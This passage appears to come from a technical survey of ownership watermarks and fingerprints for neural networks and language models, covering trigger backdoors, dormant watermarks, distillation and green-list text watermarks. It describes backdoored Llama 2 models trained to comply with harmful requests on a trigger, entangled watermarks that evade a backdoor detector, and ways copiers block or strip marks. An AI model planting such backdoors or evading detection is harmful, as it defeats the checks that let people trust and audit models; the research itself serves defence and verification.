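An attacker may also find the pattern without the owner's help. Jia and colleagues ran a standard backdoor detector, which looks for a small change that makes a model assign other pictures to one class. It gives each model a suspicion score and flags scores above 2. On Fashion-MNIST, networks with an ordinary watermark averaged 8.84, while those with the entangled watermark averaged 1.24 and were not flagged. The entangled watermark makes the fault harder for this detector to find, but the fault is still in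 the model.

Shao and colleagues compare the harm from different watermarks by adding the triggers to the ordinary test pictures and counting every planted label as an error. With 1,024 triggers, models with backdoor watermarks score about ten points below their ordinary accuracy. This drop depends mainly on how many triggers the owner plants, and reveals little about how easily an attacker could find or use one. A more direct way to address the problem is to design the watermark so that the released model answers its triggers correctly.

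### Dormant watermarks

Fu and Li (2023), in *OVLA*, proposed a backdoor that stays inactive until the owner changes the model's weights in a secret way. The released network has weights $\theta$, and the key is a set of numbers $\delta$ that the verifier adds to the weights of one layer. In addition to the ordinary training loss, the owner makes this sum small:

$$\sum_{x \in D_T} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\theta), C(x)\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_{x \in D} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\theta+\delta), C(x)\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_{x \in D_T} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\theta+\delta), T(x)\big)$$

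Here $D$ is the ordinary data, $D_T$ the triggers, $C(x)$ the true label and $T(x)$ the planted one. The first term trains the released network to give triggers their true labels. The other two train the unlocked network to give ordinary pictures their true labels and triggers their planted ones.

Fu and Li tested this on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. The marked networks' accuracy ranged from 1.4 points below that of unmarked networks to 3 points above. Before unlocking, the marked networks gave triggers the planted label about as often as chance, and after unlocking they did so for at least 99.9% of triggers. The CIFAR-10 watermark survived fine-tuning with a fifth of the training data. A backdoor detector classified the released networks as clean.

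The owner gives up black-box testing, because the verifier needs the suspect model's weights to apply the key. The scheme also relies on a trusted authority to issue keys, so that nobody can design a key to fit a model they did not make.

The watermark does not reliably protect against extraction either. Fu and Li prove that another network can give nearly the same answers as the marked model on ordinary inputs, yet match the planted labels little more often than chance when unlocked with the same key. They present this as a security benefit, since a thief cannot learn the watermark by querying the model. It also means that a copy extracted from the model's answers need not inherit the watermark.

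Fu and Li acknowledge that an attacker could plant a dormant backdoor during training and activate it later by altering the deployed model's weights. They consider this unlikely in most settings because the attacker would need access at both stages.

### Marks in a model's explanations

Shao and colleagues keep the correct label on each trigger and hide the watermark in which parts of the picture affect the model's confidence. Their method adapts LIME, a technique for explaining a model's answers:

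1. The verifier divides the trigger picture into $k$ parts, one for each bit of the watermark.
2. The verifier hides random combinations of parts and records the model's confidence in the true class each time.
3. A linear model estimates how much each part contributes. A positive contribution stands for 1 and a negative one for −1.

If hiding the top-left part usually lowers the model's confidence, that part contributes positively and its bit is 1. In matrix form, the contributions are

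$$W = (M^\top M + \lambda I)^{-1} M^\top v$$

Each row of $M$ records which parts were visible in one query, $v$ lists the model's confidence in each query, and $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable. The owner trains the model until the signs of $W$ encode the watermark, while continuing to train it to answer the trigger correctly.

With a 64-bit watermark, ResNet-18 lost at most 0.2 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on the ImageNet task. With 1,024 bits, the losses rose to as much as 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on the ImageNet task. At least 98.9% of the bits were correct in every test, compared with about half for unmarked models. The method also worked on GPT-2, an early language model, but a 128-bit watermark made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

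The verifier has to send many altered versions of the same picture, often hundreds, which a suspicious operator could notice. The method works best when the service returns confidence scores. The main removal tests covered fine-tuning, pruning and attempts to overwrite or unlearn the mark, all starting from the marked weights. They therefore do not show whether an extracted copy would yield the same explanations for its answers.

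*StealthMark* (2026) uses a similar idea for models that outline organs or lesions in medical images. A separate detector recognises the marked model's response to a trigger, and LIME's explanation of the detector's decision takes the form of a QR code. A court would easily recognise the code, but it is convincing evidence only if the detector does not respond to unmarked models.

### A watermark for robots

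*Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents GuardVLA, a watermark for models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. A wrong movement can injure someone, so an error in these models can do more harm than a wrong label on a test server. The models are also hard to tell apart by behaviour, because two independent models may perform the same task in much the same way.

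The owner hides a fixed six-bit message in the training images but keeps the correct movements. To test a suspect model, the verifier replaces two of its internal modules. One replacement brings out the watermark. The other replaces the module that produces movements and outputs the probability that the model is marked. The robot does not have to move during the test.

Sun and colleagues tested three models on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The watermark changed average success rates by about one percentage point, down for OpenVLA-OFT and up for the other two. OpenVLA-OFT had larger losses on some groups of tasks, falling from 99.6% to 96.8% on one and from 94.4% to 91.8% on another. The detector's confidence was at least 99.7% for marked models and at most 0.6% for unmarked ones.

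An earlier version of the detector, which replaced only the output module, gave 98% confidence that an unmarked model carried the watermark. Adding the second replacement module reduced this to 0.01%, but such a detector needs tests on many independent models before anyone relies on it in a dispute.

The watermark remained detectable after fine-tuning, compression and a form of distillation. The distillation used the model's internal signals as well as its movements, so it did not test extraction by a thief with only black-box access. The ownership test also needs access to the suspect model's internal modules, which a thief is unlikely to grant voluntarily.

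## Trigger watermarks in language models whose weights are copied

A classifier picks its answer from a fixed list, but a language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running it picks one. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

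$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

An owner watermarks a model by choosing secret prompts as triggers, assigning each a fixed reply, and training the model until it almost always answers the trigger with that reply. The main schemes are for owners who release their weights under a licence, or have them stolen, and later find a similar model running behind someone else's API. The copy initially contains the watermark, so whether the watermark survives depends on what the new host does to the model.

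### The chance of an accidental match

A language model's vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens, so an unmarked model rarely gives a chosen reply by accident. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) tested four models that they had not yet marked and found that the average probability of the planned replies ranged from about 1 in 80 million to 1 in 2,000.

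They assume a more cautious figure of 1 in 1,000. Their test asks ten questions and requires two matches, so an unmarked model passes with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{10} - 10 \times 0.001 \times 0.999^{9} \approx 0.000045$$

or about 1 in 22,000. A classifier guessing among ten labels would match at least two triggers out of ten 26% of the time.

The risk of an accidental match depends on the reply the owner plants. Many chatbots begin answers with "Sure", so planting that word will lead to more accidental matches than planting a rare foreign word.

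### Nonsense triggers with one fixed reply

In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used triggers that no ordinary customer would type. Each is a random mix of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens, followed by an instruction such as the word "FINGERPRINT". All ten triggers are paired with the same reply, the Japanese word for hedgehog.

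The owner trains the model on these ten pairs and 50 ordinary instructions with normal answers, which keep the model from producing nonsense in response to other inputs. Training a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion weights this way took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

The simplest version, which adjusted all the weights, worked poorly. It lowered benchmark scores, and in ten of the eleven models tested, only 32% to 44% of the triggers still worked after fine-tuning on ordinary data. Xu, Wang and colleagues improved it in two ways:

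- **A more natural setting.** They placed the jumble inside a conversation in which a user asks the assistant to decrypt a message, and trained the model only on the reply. They then fine-tuned four marked models on three datasets each. In 11 of the 12 resulting models every trigger still worked, and in the other 75% did. Average scores on 24 benchmark tasks rose slightly, perhaps because the ordinary examples made the models better at following instructions.
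- **A private add-on.** The owner trains a small extra module along with the layer that turns tokens into numbers, and keeps the module secret. With the module attached, every trigger worked in all 51 fine-tuned models, and benchmark scores hardly changed. However, the owner needs some of the suspect model's weights to run this test, so it cannot be used through an API.

In the conversational version, after fine-tuning on one dataset, the larger Llama 2 model gave the hedgehog reply to 35.7% of inputs that only resembled the triggers, though never to ordinary ones. Xu, Wang and colleagues did not try planting more than ten pairs at once. With the private module, a model could carry three sets planted one after another, so a later developer's watermark does not necessarily erase the original owner's.

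### Replies chosen by a hash

Russinovich and colleagues' scheme, Chain & Hash, prevents the owner from choosing the replies freely. The owner writes a set $Q$ of ten questions and a list $R$ of 256 ordinary phrases, such as "Absolutely" and "Without a doubt". A hash function then selects the reply to question $q_i$:

$$j = \mathrm{Hash}(q_i \,\|\, Q \,\|\, R) \bmod 256$$

The symbol $\|$ means joining the texts together, and $j$ is the reply's position on the list. Every calculation uses every question, so rewording one question changes all ten replies unpredictably.

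This also limits accidental matches. Any answer from an unmarked model has at most a 1 in 256 chance of matching the phrase the hash selected, provided no phrase on the list is the beginning of another. Even a model that always answered with phrases from the list would pass only about once in 1,500 tests.

A dishonest accuser could still keep rewording the questions until two replies matched by chance. The test proposed by Russinovich and colleagues accepts two matches out of ten, so with suitable questions an accuser might need only about 1,500 attempts. Their figure for the chance of a successful guess, $(1/256)^{10}$, is the chance of matching all ten replies. Requiring five matches would raise the number of attempts needed to more than 4 billion, and a newly marked model that gives each planted reply 90% of the time would still pass more than 99.9% of tests.

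The questions can be either ten random tokens or natural but unusual questions. During training, the owner surrounds them with random tokens and combines them with many different system prompts, the standing instructions that a host puts before every conversation. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{fp} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{KL}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{fp}$ is the loss on the planted replies and $\mathcal{L}_{KL}$ measures how far the model's other answers have moved from the original's. The weight $\lambda$ was 1. Training stops once every planted reply has a probability of at least 90%.

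The marked models gave the planted replies with an average probability of 93.8% to 100%. In the three models already trained to follow instructions, no benchmark score fell by more than about 3.2%. The fourth, a base version of Llama 3 trained only to continue text, lost 6.2% on a mathematics benchmark when the questions were natural, but its score for following instructions rose.

The watermark needed varied system prompts during training. Without them, a system prompt telling the model to talk like a pirate disabled the watermark in every model tested. With them, the watermark's strength stayed above 99% for random questions under all seven prompts tested and averaged 82.8% for natural questions. Quantization to 8 bits, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, lowered the strength by less than 2.5 percentage points. When another model reworded the questions before the watermarked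 model received them, the strength fell from 99% to 79%. Rewording the answers left two matches out of ten, just enough to pass.

After fine-tuning, the owner had to repeat the test. Russinovich and colleagues report how many rounds of the ten questions are needed for a 99% chance of at least two matches, which can come from different rounds. For an instruction-following Llama 3 fine-tuned on medical conversations, natural questions needed at most two rounds and random ones up to 25. For the base model, random questions needed at most six rounds and natural ones up to 270. They write that random questions survive fine-tuning better, but their figures support this only for the base model.

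Repeating the questions for 270 rounds, which Russinovich and colleagues consider manageable, would make the result almost worthless. If an unmarked model gives each planted reply once in 1,000 attempts, it has about a 72% chance of passing the ownership test within 270 rounds. With 25 rounds, the chance is still 2.4%. An owner who repeats the questions therefore has to require more matches.

### Thousands of natural triggers

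A host who sees a trigger during an ownership test can then block it, so an owner with ten triggers may soon run out. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) wanted to plant thousands. Their triggers are natural sentence openings, and the replies are sensible continuations that the original model would rarely choose. For example, the planted reply to "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role" begins "as enzymes in the body".

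The method chooses the first token of the reply as follows:

1. The original model gives a probability to every token that could come next.
2. The owner ranks the tokens and sets aside the most likely ones, until their combined probability reaches 80%.
3. The owner picks one of the next three tokens at random.

Suppose the model gives "in" a probability of 70%, "throughout" 12%, "as" 5%, "for" 3% and "within" 2%. The first two words together account for more than 80%, so the owner chooses among "as", "for" and "within". In practice, the chosen tokens had an average probability of 1.4% in the original model.

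Training the model to say something slightly unusual changes it less than training it to say something absurd. To further protect the model's other abilities, the owner pulls the weights back towards their original values after each training step and mixes in text that the original model wrote. Nasery and colleagues compared the options on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 1,024 natural triggers. The last column shows the share of triggers that still worked after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard dataset of 52,000 instructions and answers.

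| Planted reply | Extra protection | Average benchmark score | Triggers surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Unlikely but sensible | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Unlikely but sensible | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

Sensible replies were better on both measures. The extra protection improved the benchmark score but weakened the watermark, so the owner has to balance the two.

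The model could hold 24,576 triggers without a significant drop in benchmark scores when the replies were sensible, but performance fell sharply beyond 256 triggers when natural triggers were paired with random replies. A smaller share of triggers survived fine-tuning as their number grew. Even so, over 60% survived when the model held 8,192, which leaves the owner with about 5,000.

A large set of triggers also helps an owner who gives each customer a different selection. In one simulation with 2,048 marked copies, three customers pooled theirs to hide any answers that differed between the copies. The owner almost always identified one of the three when the full set had more than 2,048 triggers, or about 500 per copy.

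Sensible replies are easier to match by chance. The owner picks each one at random from three candidates, which guarantees only that an unmarked model matches with a probability of at most one in three. Nasery and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, as Adi and colleagues did for classifiers, to show that the chance of a false positive is at most $e^{-2Nt^2}$, where $N$ is the number of triggers and $t$ is the margin by which the required share of matches exceeds one in three. With 1,024 triggers, keeping this risk below one in a million requires 426 matches, or about 42% of the triggers. With only ten triggers, the risk could be as high as 1 in 59,000 even if all ten match. Real unmarked models match less often than this worst case, and most gave the planted reply a probability well below 10% on most triggers. But Nasery and colleagues tested only 14 unmarked models, too few to confirm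 a very small risk.

### Noticeable triggers and forgettable ones

Nonsense triggers are durable, probably for the same reason that abstract pictures are durable as triggers in classifiers. Nasery and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary text disturbed nonsense triggers less than it disturbed natural triggers paired with random replies. Adding nonsense triggers also did little harm to the model's normal performance.

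However, these triggers are strange enough to be easily noticed. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to detect messages and answers that belonged to an ownership test. It detected those of Instructional Fingerprinting, but none of Nasery and colleagues' natural triggers and few of the replies to them. It wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of ordinary messages and answers, so a host could use such a filter without annoying many customers. *FPEdit* (2025) also reports that garbled triggers are easy to detect with filters that measure how surprising a text is.

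Natural triggers are harder to filter out, but the owner has to choose their replies carefully. A random reply is unlikely to match by chance, but the model forgets it easily and learning it damages other abilities. A sensible reply lasts longer and does less damage, but each match is weaker evidence, so the owner needs hundreds of matches instead of two.

Small errors in the trigger text can matter too. In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) randomly deleted 5% or 10% of the characters in each trigger. Instructional Fingerprinting held up fairly well. Chain & Hash was stable on Llama 2 but did poorly on the newer Llama 3, a difference the researchers could not explain.

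### Merged models

Developers often combine two models by averaging their weights, hoping to get the abilities of both. If $\theta_{fp}$ is the marked model and $\theta_c$ is an unmarked one with the same structure, the simplest merger is

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{fp} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_c$$

and the watermark weakens as the marked model's share $\alpha$ falls. Nasery and colleagues merged a marked Llama 3.1 with the instruction-following version of the same model:

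| Marked model's share | 90% | 70% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers still working | 95.1% | 86.2% | 61.1% | 10.6% | 4.5% |

If a model with 1,024 triggers were merged in equal parts with another model, the result would still pass the 42% threshold comfortably. It would not pass if the marked model made up only 20% of the merge, although the copy would then contain little of the marked model.

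*FPEdit* also found this decline as the unmarked share grew. An earlier paper, *Have You Merged My Model?* (Cong, Ran and colleagues, 2024), tested four merging methods and reported that planted fingerprints survived better than watermarks on generated text. The fingerprints' success rate stayed above 50%. The Chain & Hash paper does not report a merging test.

### Tests by other researchers

The designers' results look less reliable when other researchers repeat the tests. Gloaguen and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, watermarked three models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, used three models with 3 or 7 billion weights. Both teams then made changes that a host might make for ordinary reasons, such as adding a system prompt, and others that might be meant to hide the copy, such as rewording messages.

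Gloaguen and colleagues ran each ownership test five times. The table counts the combinations of model and change in which the owner could still identify the copy every time. Pruning means setting some of the weights to zero to reduce the computing power needed to run a model.

| Change by the host | Instructional (Gloaguen) | Scalable (Gloaguen) | Chain & Hash (Sun) | Instructional (Sun) | Scalable (Sun) |
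|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Quantization | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Pruning | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Reworded messages or answers | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 8 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Chain & Hash did best overall, which supports its designers' decision to train with varied system prompts. It was weakest against fine-tuning, failing after training on two general instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, though it survived training on mathematics problems and French conversations.

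Scalable Fingerprinting did worst, even though it gives the model's owner over a thousand triggers. Short system prompts defeated the ownership test in most cases. Nasery and colleagues had seen this weakness themselves. When they wrapped the triggers in other instructions, the share that worked fell from 99.2% to 55.1%, and training the model with varied prompts restored it to 98.5%. Russinovich and colleagues also found that the published code did badly under unusual system prompts. One of the code's settings raised the success rate from below 10% to about 90%, but it also made the model less reliable at following system prompts in normal use.

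The two teams got very different results for Instructional Fingerprinting. In one study it survived most rewording but did not usually survive fine-tuning, while in the other it survived no rewording but usually survived fine-tuning. Its designers had reported an average success rate of 97.9% after fine-tuning, on base models with 7 to 13 billion weights. Gloaguen and colleagues used smaller models already trained to follow instructions, and the watermark survived best in the largest of the three. Sun and colleagues planted it by training a small set of added weights. An owner therefore has to test the watermark on the model they plan to release, since a success rate from another model may not apply.

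Each team was also promoting its own design, which passed all of that team's tests of these changes. But when Sun and colleagues tested Gloaguen and colleagues' design, it failed after fine-tuning on three of the four datasets and, on a Llama model, under three of the four system prompts. Gloaguen and colleagues hide a statistical pattern in the model's French answers and need about 1,000 queries to read it. Sun and colleagues plant characteristic sentence structures in answers on one subject, such as mathematics. Neither design relies on fixed replies. Sun and colleagues found no large loss of quality for any of the older schemes, but they used only about 100 questions per benchmark, too few to detect a small loss.

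These comparisons mostly cover hosts who do not know how the watermark works. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten schemes against a host who knows the method but not the secret triggers, and wants to keep the model useful. The host blocked every ownership query for eight schemes, including Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain & Hash and Scalable Fingerprinting, and between 65% and 94% of queries for the other two.

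## Whether a language model's watermark passes to a model trained on its answers

A thief who distils a language model through its API is unlikely to send the owner's secret phrase, so the collected answers probably won't include the planted reply. Ordinary trigger-based watermarks in image classifiers usually don't pass to extracted copies for the same reason.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested whether backdoors survive distillation, using six versions of Llama 2 with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. They distilled each of these teachers into a clean Llama 2, the student, using prompts from the Alpaca dataset, only about 1% of which contained the trigger words. The triggers worked on 10% to 93% of test requests in the teachers but on at most 5.7% in the students. Even without a trigger, the students complied with up to 4.3%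 of requests.

This test favoured the watermark. The teacher and students started from the same family of models, and the students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every token, which a thief who sees only text doesn't get. An owner therefore needs a watermark that affects the answers to prompts a thief is likely to send.

### Trigger words that shift embeddings

Some companies sell embeddings instead of written answers. The customer sends a text and receives a vector, a list of numbers representing the text's meaning, which programs can use to sort or search texts. A thief can train a copy to return similar vectors. *Are You Copying My Model?* (Peng, Yi and colleagues, 2023) introduces EmbMarker, a watermark for these services.

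The owner picks 20 trigger words of moderate frequency, between 0.5% and 1% in a general collection of texts, and a secret target vector $e_t$. For a text containing the set of words $S$, the service then computes

$$Q(S) = \frac{\min(|S \cap T|,\, m)}{m}, \qquad e_p = \frac{(1-Q(S))\,e_o + Q(S)\,e_t}{\|(1-Q(S))\,e_o + Q(S)\,e_t\|}$$

Here $T$ is the set of trigger words, $e_o$ is the original vector and $e_p$ is the one the customer receives. Peng and colleagues set $m$ to 4, so a text with one trigger word gets a mix of three quarters original vector and one quarter target vector. Few texts contain more than one trigger word, so customers rarely receive a heavily altered vector. The service alters the vectors as it sends them out, so stolen weights would carry no watermark.

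To test a suspect service, the owner sends it some texts made of four trigger words and others made of four ordinary words. If the service is a copy, its vectors for the trigger texts should be closer to the target than those for the ordinary texts. The owner measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Peng and colleagues marked vectors from an OpenAI embedding service, then trained BERT-based copies of the service. The table shows how much closer trigger texts were to the target than ordinary texts were, in hundredths of cosine similarity. The rare-trigger method is an older backdoor that uses one unusual word.

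| Texts | Copy of unmarked service | Copy with rare trigger | Copy with EmbMarker | Customer's accuracy, unmarked and marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | −0.07 | 1.35 | 4.07 | 93.8%, 93.6% |
| MIND (news) | −0.76 | −2.08 | 4.64 | 77.3%, 77.3% |
| AG News | 0.72 | −2.04 | 12.85 | 93.7%, 93.7% |
| Enron (email) | −0.21 | −0.50 | 6.17 | 94.7%, 94.8% |

The EmbMarker copies were detectable on all four collections, with p-values below 1 in 100,000. The watermark hardly affected customers who used the vectors to classify texts. The copies responded to texts with four triggers even when the thief's data included no text with that many. The rare trigger word didn't transfer reliably, probably because it seldom or never appeared in the thief's texts.

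The p-values may make the evidence look stronger than it is. On MIND and AG News, copies of the unmarked service also treated the two groups of texts slightly differently, consistently across five runs. Some difference is natural because the twenty words differ in meaning from other words, and with enough test texts even a small difference becomes statistically significant. An owner would do better to compare the size of the difference with the differences found in several unmarked models.

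A thief can defeat the basic test by transforming every vector in the same way, which keeps the service useful but moves its vectors away from the target. Peng and colleagues then requested a vector for a chosen text from the suspect service and used that as the target. This version identified the copies on all four collections. EmbMarker still pulls every marked vector towards a single point, so a thief can look for one common direction. *WARDEN* (2024), a later watermark for embedding services, uses multiple directions.

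### Common words and common subjects

De Muri and colleagues applied a similar idea to models that write text. They chose three words that are common in a distillation dataset but rarely appear together, and trained the teacher to reply in French when a prompt contained all three. Each word on its own slightly raises the teacher's probability of replying in French. The answer usually stays in English, but a student trained to imitate the teacher's probabilities learns to associate the words with French from many of these small shifts.

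The table shows how often the models replied in French. The last row matters most to owners because its teacher and student models came from different companies.

| Teacher and student | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to smaller Qwen2.5 | 82.9% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 to Llama 2 | 89.8% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 to Mistral | 89.8% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

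Transfer was stronger when more of the distillation prompts contained at least one trigger word, and it also depended on the planted behaviour. When the trigger was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, the Mistral student complied about as often without the trigger (21.1%) as with it (20.7%). The student had learned the behaviour but not its connection with the trigger, so an owner could not have used the trigger as a test.

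This method would degrade a commercial service, because the marked teachers replied in French to between 2.8% and 4.1% of prompts without the trigger. In the experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, so the results don't show that the trigger would survive in a copy trained on text alone.

In *The Shape of Ownership*, by contrast, the students learned from text alone. The researchers taught a model to use characteristic sentence structures in its mathematics answers. They distilled it using 1,000 prompts, a varying share of which were school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, and then asked each student 100 more. An owner needs at least 22 answers with these structures to identify a copy.

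| Mathematics problems in the training prompts | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked answers out of 100 | 0 | 57 | 78 | 82 | 93 |

Fifty mathematics answers were enough to pass on the watermark. The students never produced the marked structures on general questions, so the owner has to test them on mathematics. A thief who wants the model's mathematical ability has to ask it mathematics questions, and so is unlikely to avoid this kind of trigger by accident. However, these are the designers' own results, and the thief did not try to rewrite the answers.

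In *Asking Back* (2026), the owner adds a hidden instruction that gives the model a recognisable habit in conversation, without changing its weights or token probabilities. Another model trained on the answers picks up the habit. However, a thief who notices a frequent habit could edit it out of the answers before training.

A test can also use prompts designed around the original model's existing behaviour. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) adds optimised text to ordinary questions to push the owner's model towards a particular answer. A Llama 2 student trained on ordinary answers from a Mistral teacher matched the teacher's fingerprint 88% of the time, up from 31% before training. Three competing fingerprints showed no increase. But the student's accuracy on the questions also rose, from 53% to 69%, so a Llama 2 model trained on a different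 teacher's answers would be a fairer comparison than the student before training.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can inherit a teacher model's trait from text that seems unrelated to it, an effect they call subliminal learning. In one experiment, they prompted a teacher to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything other than numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than it had before training.

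Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when teacher and student started from different base models. A rival that trains its own base model, or starts from a public one, would therefore probably not inherit the trait. Most companies that might copy a leading commercial model through an API are in this position, because the weights of those models are secret. If the effect did carry over between different base models, an owner could mark every answer without using triggers or visible patterns.

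Even with a shared base, changes in training can weaken or remove the effect. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied open models trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA's rank setting controls how many weights it adds. A preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while at very low or very high ranks the effect was weak or absent. When they trained all the model's weights, the effect disappeared.

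The system prompt used in the test also mattered. One Qwen student, trained with its standard system prompt, named wolves 50.4% of the time under that prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. With no system prompt, the trained student named wolves 12.9% of the time. An owner cannot know which system prompt a thief used in training, so a subliminal trait would be poor evidence of copying even between models with the same base.

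### Statistical marks in every answer

The main alternative to a trigger is the kind of statistical pattern that developers use to identify machine-written text. A common version works as follows:

1. Before the model writes a token, the software combines the preceding few tokens with a secret key and uses the result to select a random part of the vocabulary, called the green list.
2. It adds a small amount $\delta$ to the score of every green token, which makes the model slightly more likely to choose one.
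3. To test a text, the owner recreates the green lists with the key and counts the green tokens.

A student trained on this text learns some of the same preferences. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, developed tests for this effect. They call it radioactivity, a term that Sablayrolles and colleagues had introduced in 2020 for images that leave a trace in classifiers trained on them. If a green list contains a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, an unmarked model should choose green tokens about $\gamma N$ times in $N$ tokens. The number of standard deviations by which the actual count $G$ exceeds this is

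$$z = \frac{G - \gamma N}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)N}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$ and 600,000 tokens, the expected count is 150,000 and the standard deviation is about 335. A count of 151,430 or more (25.24% instead of 25%) would occur by chance about once in 100,000 tests. The test can therefore detect that a student was trained on watermarked answers even when the bias is far too small for a reader to notice.

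Sander and colleagues had Llama 2 write 100,000 instructions and answers, and used them to train the original Llama, which Meta had built from different data. Varying the share of watermarked text had little effect on most of the student's benchmark scores. Detection depended heavily on what the owner could see:

| What the owner has | Share of training text with the watermark | Chance of such a result from an unmarked model |
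|---|---|---|
| The student's answers only | 10% | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| The student's token probabilities | 5% | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| The student's token probabilities | 10% | Below 1 in 10 billion |
| The student's answers and a record of the thief's queries | 1% | Below 1 in 10 billion |

The test based on answers alone needed roughly 10,000 queries. It can also wrongly implicate innocent developers if it scores phrases from the prompt, which any model may repeat. The test prompts contained watermarked text, so when Sander and colleagues scored every distinct combination of tokens, student models that had never been trained on watermarked text appeared to be copies, with p-values below $10^{-30}$. The false evidence disappeared once they excluded phrases from the prompts.

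The watermark passes best when each green list depends on very few preceding tokens, because the student then sees the same combinations many times. In a test of 30,000 tokens, the typical p-value was about $10^{-44}$ when the list depended on one preceding token, $10^{-10}$ with two and 0.04 with four. The owner also has to test text similar to what the student was trained on. When the student was trained on English, the evidence was much weaker in other languages.

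A positive result shows that the student trained on watermarked text, but not that its developer extracted the model. The developer could have innocently collected AI-written text that people posted online, or training examples that hired workers produced with a chatbot without saying so. The share of watermarked text, and whether it is concentrated in one subject, may help distinguish such contamination from extraction.

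### Copiers who try to lose the mark

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, tested whether a thief could remove the watermark but keep the student model's new abilities. Their teacher model generated 200,000 questions and answers with either a green-list watermark or SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. They tried two categories of removal, one before training the student and one after.

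Rewriting the answers before training weakened the watermark but did not always remove it. Rewriting that targeted patterns inferred from the watermark left no detectable trace of it. However, this also lowered the scores of Llama models trained on the answers by 26% to 51% on MT-Bench, a test of written answers, compared with 15% to 32% for general rewriting.

Counteracting the watermark after training, as the student generates text, did much less harm. The Llama student's scores never fell by more than 5% on the three benchmarks, and p-values stayed above 0.01 in every test. Some of the green-list watermark seems to have remained, though Pan and colleagues describe the removal as thorough. In their results for the simplest version, the p-value fell from 0.08 for 1,000 tokens to 0.03 for 2,000 and 0.01 for 3,000. If that trend continued, an owner who collected 30,000 tokens would have very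 strong evidence.

A student model that learns from several teachers may lose a watermark even if no one tries to remove it. Pan and colleagues trained one student on equal amounts of text from two teachers, one with a green-list watermark and one with SynthID-Text. The p-value for the green-list watermark rose from about $10^{-28}$ to $10^{-9}$, and the p-value for SynthID-Text rose from $10^{-10}$ to 0.003. Adding more teachers without adding more text made detection even harder and did not reduce the student's performance. A company that copies several rivals may therefore be harder to catch than a company that copies one.

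Green lists that depend on more preceding tokens are harder for a thief to work out, but they also pass poorly to students. Even with a million tokens of the student's text and no attempt to remove the watermark, Pan and colleagues could not detect SynthID-Text when it depended on two preceding tokens, or the green-list watermark when it depended on three.

### Marks designed for distillation

A standard green-list watermark gives every green token the same boost, including words the model would almost never use. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, instead estimate which tokens would teach a student the most about the watermark. They use a small stand-in for the unknown student and change the score of token $t$ in proportion to

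$$\Delta_t = q_t\,\big(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L\big), \qquad L = \sum_{i \in S} q_i$$

Here $q_t$ is the probability the stand-in assigns to the token, and $S$ is the green list. The term in double-struck type is 1 if the token is green and 0 otherwise.

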